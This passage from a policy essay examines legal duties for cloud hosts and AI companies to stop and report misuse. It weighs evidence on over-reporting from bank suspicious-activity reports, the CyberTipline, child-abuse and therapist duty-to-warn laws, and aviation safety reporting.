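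In the United States, perhaps nobody who could switch off the server has to report the attack. The 2024 proposal would not have changed that. Under it, a host or reseller that had identified the criminal as a foreigner would have had a name and address to give police with a warrant, but both might have been false.

In the European Union, a detailed notice from the hospital would give the host good reason to stop the server. The host would probably also have to tell the authorities if the attack disrupted emergency care, but it might not have to if the attack only copied billing records.

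The reseller and the host could also leave the matter to each other. The host may forward the hospital's complaint and do nothing more, while the reseller does not open it until Monday because it is a small company with nobody on duty at night. The law should make the host follow up. It could give the reseller a few hours to act and then require the host to disconnect the server itself. If the attack is still causing harm, the host would have to disconnect the server without waiting.

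If the developer and the host both have to act, they can interfere with each other. Suppose the criminal were using a commercial model through a host's platform, and the developer were briefly watching his accounts to find the rest of his group. After receiving the hospital's notice, the host might ban him at once to keep its European protection, which would alert him that he had been found. The host might also delete records the developer needed.

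A statute could prevent this by requiring the first company that confirms an attack to tell any other company that could stop it. The companies would block the harmful traffic immediately, preserve the records and agree on who would send the report. The others would not have to file duplicates, but would answer the authority's questions about what they alone could see. The host should keep its protection during any short delay the authority had approved before a visible ban.

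A cloud host's duty for the machines it rents out should not depend on reading their content. When the host receives a credible, detailed complaint, it should have to investigate quickly, using the billing and traffic records it already has. If the evidence supports the complaint, the host should isolate the machine, save a copy for investigators and report serious attacks. The law would have to give it clear permission to make that report.

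### Objections to policing through hosts

Companies keep their most valuable secrets on rented machines, and they may not trust a host that studies what they do there. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even technical readings can reveal something about a customer's data, but they argue that their scheme would affect a few large corporations and that privacy law protects corporate information less than personal data. That argument does not apply to the 2024 proposal, which would have required records on every foreign customer, including an individual renting one small server. A duty that begins with a specific complaint intrudes on far fewer people.

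Halting a customer can also hurt others who share the service. Disconnecting the reseller in the example would stop the criminal, but it might also take hundreds of shops offline. Even a single account may belong to an innocent company whose password the criminal stole and which may run something important on its other machines. The host should therefore isolate only as much of the service as it must to stop the attack. It should suspend a whole reseller only if the reseller refuses to help or the host cannot separate the attacker from everyone else.

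Strict rules may drive customers to hosts in other countries, and Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on many governments adopting it. The November 2026 rule partly avoids this problem because it applies to American-controlled chips wherever they are. To comply, foreign data centres may have to learn about their customers' customers. The rule gives the United States considerable power over companies that need hundreds of advanced chips, but it has little effect on a criminal who needs only eight, or who can use a slower model on a home computer.

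That limits what host duties can achieve, but reputable hosts have fast machines and network addresses that other companies are less likely to block, so there is some benefit in forcing attackers to give those up. The benefit does not justify collecting identity documents from millions of customers, most of whom will never attack anyone.

The last objection is that these duties could harm competition. Amazon, Microsoft and Google develop their own models while renting computers to other AI companies. A host that monitors a rival's workloads could learn when the rival is training a new model and how large the model is. A host with a duty to halt misuse could also use that duty to justify suspending a competitor. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited because their rules would cover few companies, but those companies are the most likely to compete with their hosts.

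A host's report can have serious consequences for a tenant. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline followed a finding by researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models. The weakness they found was real, and no public evidence suggests a commercial motive. But when a host reports a competitor, a regulator should check the evidence independently before ordering a broad halt.

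Hosts should keep their compliance staff and records separate from the teams that build and sell their own models. A host could isolate a rival's machine during an active attack, but should need a regulator's approval to suspend the rival's whole account for longer than a day or two. When a company trains a model in its own data centres, it is both host and developer, so an outside inspector has to do the checking.

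## What compulsory reporting has done in other fields

Banks, internet companies, teachers, therapists and pilots have reported dangers to the authorities for decades, some because the law requires it and some voluntarily. Where reporting is compulsory, the law usually punishes a missed report more heavily than a mistaken one.

### When it pays to report

Suppose a company cares only about money. Let c be the cost of filing one report, F the cost of failing to report a user who turns out to be dangerous, and p the chance that the user is dangerous. Keeping quiet costs the company p × F on average, so it gains by reporting whenever:

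p > c / F

If c is $50 and F is $1 million, the threshold is 0.005%, or one user in 20,000. In the earlier chatbot example about false positives, about 0.1% of the users the software flagged were dangerous. That is 20 times the threshold, so the company would save money by sending all 100,000 flags to the authorities without paying anyone to read them.

| Cost of filing | Cost of a missed report | Company gains by reporting above |
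|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1 million | 0.005% |
| $1,070 | $1 million | 0.107% |
| $50 | $100 million | 0.00005% |

The second row uses a figure from banking. American banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, according to an industry survey described in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The official estimate was 1.98 hours. At 21.41 hours and an assumed $50 an hour, a report would cost about $1,070, just enough to stop the chatbot company from forwarding unread flags. A report that takes one click would encourage the company to forward them.

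The third row may better describe a company that fears another shooting like Tumbler Ridge. Losing the lawsuits over that shooting could cost OpenAI far more than any likely fine. With $100 million at stake, the threshold for reporting a user falls to a one-in-two-million chance that the user is dangerous. A randomly chosen user of the illustrative service has a one-in-a-million chance, so the company would report everybody. No real company would do this, because its customers would leave, and c should include that loss too. But customers can object only to reports they hear about, and none of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied promises to tell users when it has reported them.

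### How higher fines can leave the authorities knowing less

The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, worked out what this incentive does to the authorities who receive the reports. His model has one bank, one government and one payment:

1. The payment is either honest or money laundering. The bank examines it, at some cost, and sees a high or low signal of suspicion that is usually right.
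2. The bank decides whether to report. It cannot convey how suspicious it is, so the government learns only whether there is a report.
3. The government decides how hard to investigate.
4. If it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an honest payment.

Suppose that 1% of payments are money laundering and a bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A payment with a high signal then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has a 0.11% chance. If the bank reports only payments with a high signal, the government can focus on those most likely to be laundering.

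Suppose that a report costs $50 and that all laundering is eventually discovered. Ignoring the cost of examining payments, a fine above $600 makes the bank report payments with high signals, and a fine above about $44,600 makes it report those with low signals too. The government then receives a report on every payment, and each payment has a 1% chance of being laundering, the same as if the bank had reported nothing.

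Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative. He also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder and a bank that kept quiet is more likely to get caught. The same reasoning applies to mass shootings, which police, journalists and victims' lawyers all investigate closely. A very large statutory fine would add little to a company's fear of failing to report a killer, but would encourage it to report more doubtful cases.

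The evidence for the model is suggestive. Takáts observed that American fines and bank reports had both risen over the previous decade while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. But prosecutions may have fallen because prosecutors had other priorities after September 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after official inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. Strict supervision therefore does not necessarily produce useless reports, at least when it takes the form of inspections rather than enormous fines.

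The model also assumes that a report carries almost no detail. But an AI company can attach the conversation to its report, so a skilled reader could still pick out the serious cases. Over-reporting would then waste readers' time but wouldn't hide those cases, unless there were too few readers to get through the reports.

### Bank reports

American financial firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

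Estimates of how many bank reports are useful depend on who makes them. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and wants lighter rules, studied 640,000 reports from 2017 and found that about 4% led to any follow-up from law enforcement. But a bank learns of a follow-up only if investigators contact it, and they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Investigators and other authorised users ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's records in 2025.

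In nearly 80% of the tax authority's criminal investigations in 2025, a bank had filed a suspicious activity report on the main subject, according to the IRS (2026). But only 11.7% of investigations began with a bank filing of any kind, so the reports mostly help investigators who already have a suspect. FinCEN also reports that in 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" bank filings, but it does not estimate how many of those arrests depended on the filings. About nine in ten of the database users who answered FinCEN's survey found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what the survey can show.

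This record only weakly supports compulsory police referrals about violence. A bank report can be useful years later, when an investigator searches for a name, but a report about a planned shooting is useful mainly before the shooting. To get the same benefit, the authorities would have to keep a searchable archive of people's most private conversations, nearly all of them harmless. FedScoop reported an inspector general's findings that FinCEN has not followed several data-protection rules even with financial records. The record more strongly supports compulsory reports about hacking, because a payment or network address from one attack can identify the people behind the next.

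When a bank files a mistaken report, the customer bears the harm, and American law forbids the bank to reveal that it filed the report. Takáts mentions that even Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was the subject of a false report. Most customers lack Dole's connections and would find such a mistake harder to correct.

### The CyberTipline

NCMEC's CyberTipline, the model for Van Dort's proposed tipline for violent threats, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC classed 18.8 million as "referrals", which contain enough information for the police to act on, and 4.5 million as "informational", which contain too little or concern images that many people have already reported. These figures add up to more than the year's total, and NCMEC does not explain why. They suggest that about four in five reports were usable, which is not the same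 as the share that led to an investigation.

NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman and colleagues at Stanford University interviewed police officers who said they could not investigate every report and struggled to tell which ones would lead them to a child suffering abuse.

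AI has greatly increased the number of reports, but many of the new ones contain little useful information. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding suspected abuse images in data for training models, and none contained anything the police could act on. Another 133,000 reports mentioned AI but didn't include enough detail to show how anyone had used it. Amazon may have done just what the law required, and that is a problem with any duty that companies can meet by filing reports, whether or not the reports are useful.

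In 2024 Congress extended companies' reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult seeks sex from someone they believe to be a child. In 2025 reports of enticement rose by 158%, to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose by 323%. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children considers the trafficking figures more realistic than earlier ones, when companies under-reported the crime. The increase shows that compulsion produces reports, but it doesn't show how many more children the police reached.

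The online enticement of children is the closest existing parallel to a violent conversation with a chatbot, because a company often has to judge words instead of matching a known image. But an enticement offender has usually approached a particular child, and the messages are part of the crime, whereas someone who describes a shooting to a chatbot may not have approached anyone.

Mistaken reports can do serious harm even when the evidence is an image. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, which held years of email and family photographs.

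### Teachers and doctors

The clearest evidence that mandatory reporting can help identify more victims comes from Western Australia, where a 2009 law required doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. Mathews, Lee and Norman (2016), in *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification of child sexual abuse*, followed reports from these professions over seven years. Average annual reports rose from 662 before the law to 2,448 after it, and the cases that investigators substantiated rose from 160 to 327 a year.

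The law roughly doubled the number of abused children whom the authorities identified, but the share of reports that investigators confirmed fell from 24% to 13%. Each additional confirmed case came with about ten additional unconfirmed reports. Some of the children in those unconfirmed reports were probably victims too, since a lack of proof does not mean that nothing happened. The study had no comparison state, so training and publicity may explain part of the rise.

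The authorities also needed time to adjust. In the first two years they investigated a smaller share of reports than before, and the share recovered only later. A country that imposes a duty on chatbot companies should expect the same and hire assessors first.

American figures show the burden on families on a larger scale. In 2022 child protection agencies responded to reports about roughly 3.1 million children and found about 559,000 to be victims, according to the federal government's *Child Maltreatment 2022*. Officials still questioned most of the other families about how they treated their children.

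A chatbot company would probably do worse than the Australian professionals. A teacher sees a pupil every day and can notice a bruise or a change in behaviour. The reviewers in the illustrative service see only the chats, and they make about 56 false referrals for each true one. The child-abuse evidence therefore supports a reporting duty more strongly for people who know the person concerned than for a company that sees only an account.

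### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

Griffin Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, found more killings in states that adopted a duty to report violent patients, though such a duty should reduce killings if it works. He later published the work in the *Journal of Law and Economics* as *Doing Their Duty* (2014).

Edwards compared homicide rates in each American state before and after it adopted a duty to warn for therapists, using data from 1981 to 2003. He controlled for national trends, each state's own trend, and factors such as income, policing, alcohol taxes and cocaine. Laws that required therapists to warn were associated with about 5% more homicides. Laws that only permitted a warning had no significant effect. He argues that mandatory laws lead dangerous patients to avoid therapy or hide their violent thoughts, and lead therapists to avoid dangerous patients.

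Some of his checks support this. The effect was about seven percentage points larger when he left out killings by strangers, as one would expect if the laws affect patients who might kill someone they know. He also tested whether the laws were associated with car theft, larceny and robbery, which they should not affect. Only three of 30 estimates were significant at the 10% level, about what chance would produce.

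There are still good reasons for doubt:

- **The size of the effect.** Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental-health services commit about 10% of homicides. If that held in America, killings by patients would have to rise by about half to push up the total by 5%, unless many of the extra killers were people who had stayed away from treatment altogether.
- **The classification of states.** Edwards counted 33 states with a compulsory duty, but another review counted 27, as Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, point out. He included states such as Alabama and Georgia, where courts had only indicated that they would impose a duty in a suitable case.
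- **Therapists' knowledge.** In a survey that Johnson and colleagues describe, 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law. If therapists cannot tell a compulsory law from a permissive one, it is hard to see why only the compulsory ones would cost lives.
- **The stability of the estimate.** An early draft put the rise at about 9%, judging by the headline of a blog post by Behar (2010), *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*.
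- **The method.** Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, showed that comparisons of this kind can mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time.

The study is a reason to take seriously the risk that reporting duties make people stay silent, but its results are too fragile to show that a reporting law for chatbots would cause deaths. They also don't support the assumption that such a law must save lives.

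The survey also reveals a problem that does not depend on the homicide figures. Some 41% of the psychologists wrongly believed that they should warn the victim and the police even when the chance of violence seemed low or uncertain. Yet therapists seldom lose in court. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) examined 70 appeals between 1985 and 2006, of which victims won only six outright, according to Johnson and colleagues. Fear of liability can therefore cause over-reporting even when the risk of losing in court is small.

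The police were also unprepared for the warnings. Among officers surveyed in Michigan and North Carolina in 1998 and 1999, 45% of stations had received at least one such warning, but only 3% of officers had heard of the *Tarasoff* ruling and 24% said their station had a policy on warning victims.

New York tried a broader duty after the 2012 school shooting at Sandy Hook in Connecticut. Its SAFE Act requires mental-health professionals to report patients who are "likely" to do serious harm, so that the state can take away their guns. In 2014 the New York Times found about 34,500 names in the database, and fewer than 300 of those people had a gun permit. About 75,000 people ended up in the database, according to MDedge. The law recorded many people for each gun it removed, though it may also have stopped some people from getting a permit later.

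### Whether people stop confiding

In a 1978 survey cited by Edwards, a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts after *Tarasoff*. In a 1993 survey, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to share sensitive information. Edwards cautions that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to be rid of the liability.

Evidence from people who might seek help is more persuasive. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy et al., 2020) reports a survey of 2,462 people who had contacted an American domestic violence hotline. More than a third had at some point not asked someone for help for fear that the person would be required to report it. The respondents were victims, not potential attackers, and people who contact a hotline may differ from those who don't, but some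 stayed silent despite having a strong reason to seek help.

People may react differently to a machine than to a therapist. *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* summarises research in which people described mental-health symptoms more openly to a conversational program than to a human listener, but were more reluctant to disclose other things, such as binge drinking. If people are more open partly because nobody seems to be listening, a well-publicised reporting duty could make them less so. Chatbot users can also switch to a private model on a home computer, while a therapist's patients have no equivalent option.

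Johnson and colleagues cite a study in which therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand said it helped the relationship or did it no harm, while unannounced warnings damaged it. A chatbot company cannot safely warn a user who is about to attack someone, but it can give notice before and after the fact, as Cheon and colleagues recommend.

A company that tightens its referral policy in a single country could measure the effect directly by comparing how often users there mention violent or suicidal thoughts before and after the change, with users elsewhere as a control. Outside researchers should do the analysis, since a company that dislikes the policy might prefer an alarming result.

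### Why aviation is different

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to voluntarily report mistakes and close calls to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it involves an accident or a crime. The regulator also normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Airlines must separately report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National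 Transportation Safety Board.

Flying has become much safer since then, and people in the industry widely credit reporting with part of the improvement. Nobody can say how large a part, because cockpit warning systems, engines and training improved over the same period. The voluntary reports also come only from people who chose to file them, so they are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common those problems are.

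A pilot who reports a close call is usually describing something that has already happened, often the pilot's own mistake, and does not have to predict a crime. If the report is unimportant, an analyst loses a few minutes, whereas a mistaken report about a chatbot user can send armed police to someone's home. NASA gets candid reports largely because they do not expose the people who write them. Aviation is therefore a good model for the incident reports that developers send to regulators, including reports of near misses, but it offers little support for compulsory police referrals.

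### Designing a duty that limits over-reporting

A narrow trigger keeps harmless cases out before anyone has to sort them. Banks, by contrast, must report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. They filed about 167 million such reports between 2014 and 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Law enforcement agencies looked at only about 5.4% of those reports through FinCEN's portal, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). An AI law that required a report whenever a classifier's score passed a set threshold would probably also produce far more reports than law enforcement looks at.

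Narrowing a reporting duty reduces the number of reports less when the duty depends on suspicion. Doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%, according to FinCEN's analysis for GAO. A reporting duty for chatbots should therefore apply only when there are particular facts, such as a target or a weapon.

Careless reports should also cost something. If a company pays a penalty b for each false report, it gains by reporting only when:

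p > (c + b) / (F + b)

With c at $50, F at $1 million and b at $10,000, the threshold rises from 0.005% to about 1%. The company in the example would still report the users its reviewers had confirmed, of whom 1.75% were dangerous, but it would no longer forward unread flags. But punishing every false report would be unfair, because nearly all of the company's reports would still be false alarms. The law should penalise a company only if it skips human review or leaves out basic information it holds. Takáts's flat fee would be simpler, but it would charge careful companies as much as careless ones.

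Someone outside the company who has enough time to read the reports should screen them. Under New York's SAFE Act, county officials check clinicians' reports, but one official told the New York Times that he had stopped scrutinising each case and simply approved them. NCMEC can use software to recognise duplicates, which reduces its work because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Conversations about violence seldom repeat word for word, so a panel of threat assessors would need people to do more of the screening.

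Recipients need to tell companies which reports helped. FinCEN receives little information from law enforcement about how it uses bank reports, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*, so it has little to pass on to banks. The tax investigators began a programme in March 2025 to give banks such feedback. NCMEC notifies companies whose reports repeatedly lack substance, and it named 12 companies for which more than half of the 2025 reports did not show where the offence had occurred, including Character Technologies, xAI and Amazon's AI division. NCMEC saw marked improvement from Amazon, Grindr and xAI in early 2026. Without a control group, it is unclear whether the notices caused the improvement, but sending them takes very little effort. Police could also tell a company whether a case it referred was credible, without revealing the user's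 medical or criminal history.

Published statistics should cover what happened to the reports as well as how many there were. A total alone would have made Amazon look like the most vigilant AI company of 2025. Totals are also hard to count accurately, since updates and corrections add about 20% to the official number of bank reports, according to Thomson Reuters. A regulator should publish, for each company, how many users it referred, how many the assessors screened out, how many the police visited, and how many turned out to be harmless. It should also count attackers whom the company had flagged but not reported, because otherwise a company could improve its figures by reporting hardly anyone.

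Finally, the law should protect honest mistakes, both in reporting and in deciding not to report. American law shields a bank that reports a customer, but gives no equivalent immunity to a bank that investigates carefully and decides not to. An AI company should have the same protection for either decision if a trained reviewer examined the relevant history, applied published criteria and recorded the reasons. The protection should not extend to a company that left serious flags unread. The rule must also be simple enough for reviewers to remember, unlike the duty-to-warn laws that many psychologists misread.
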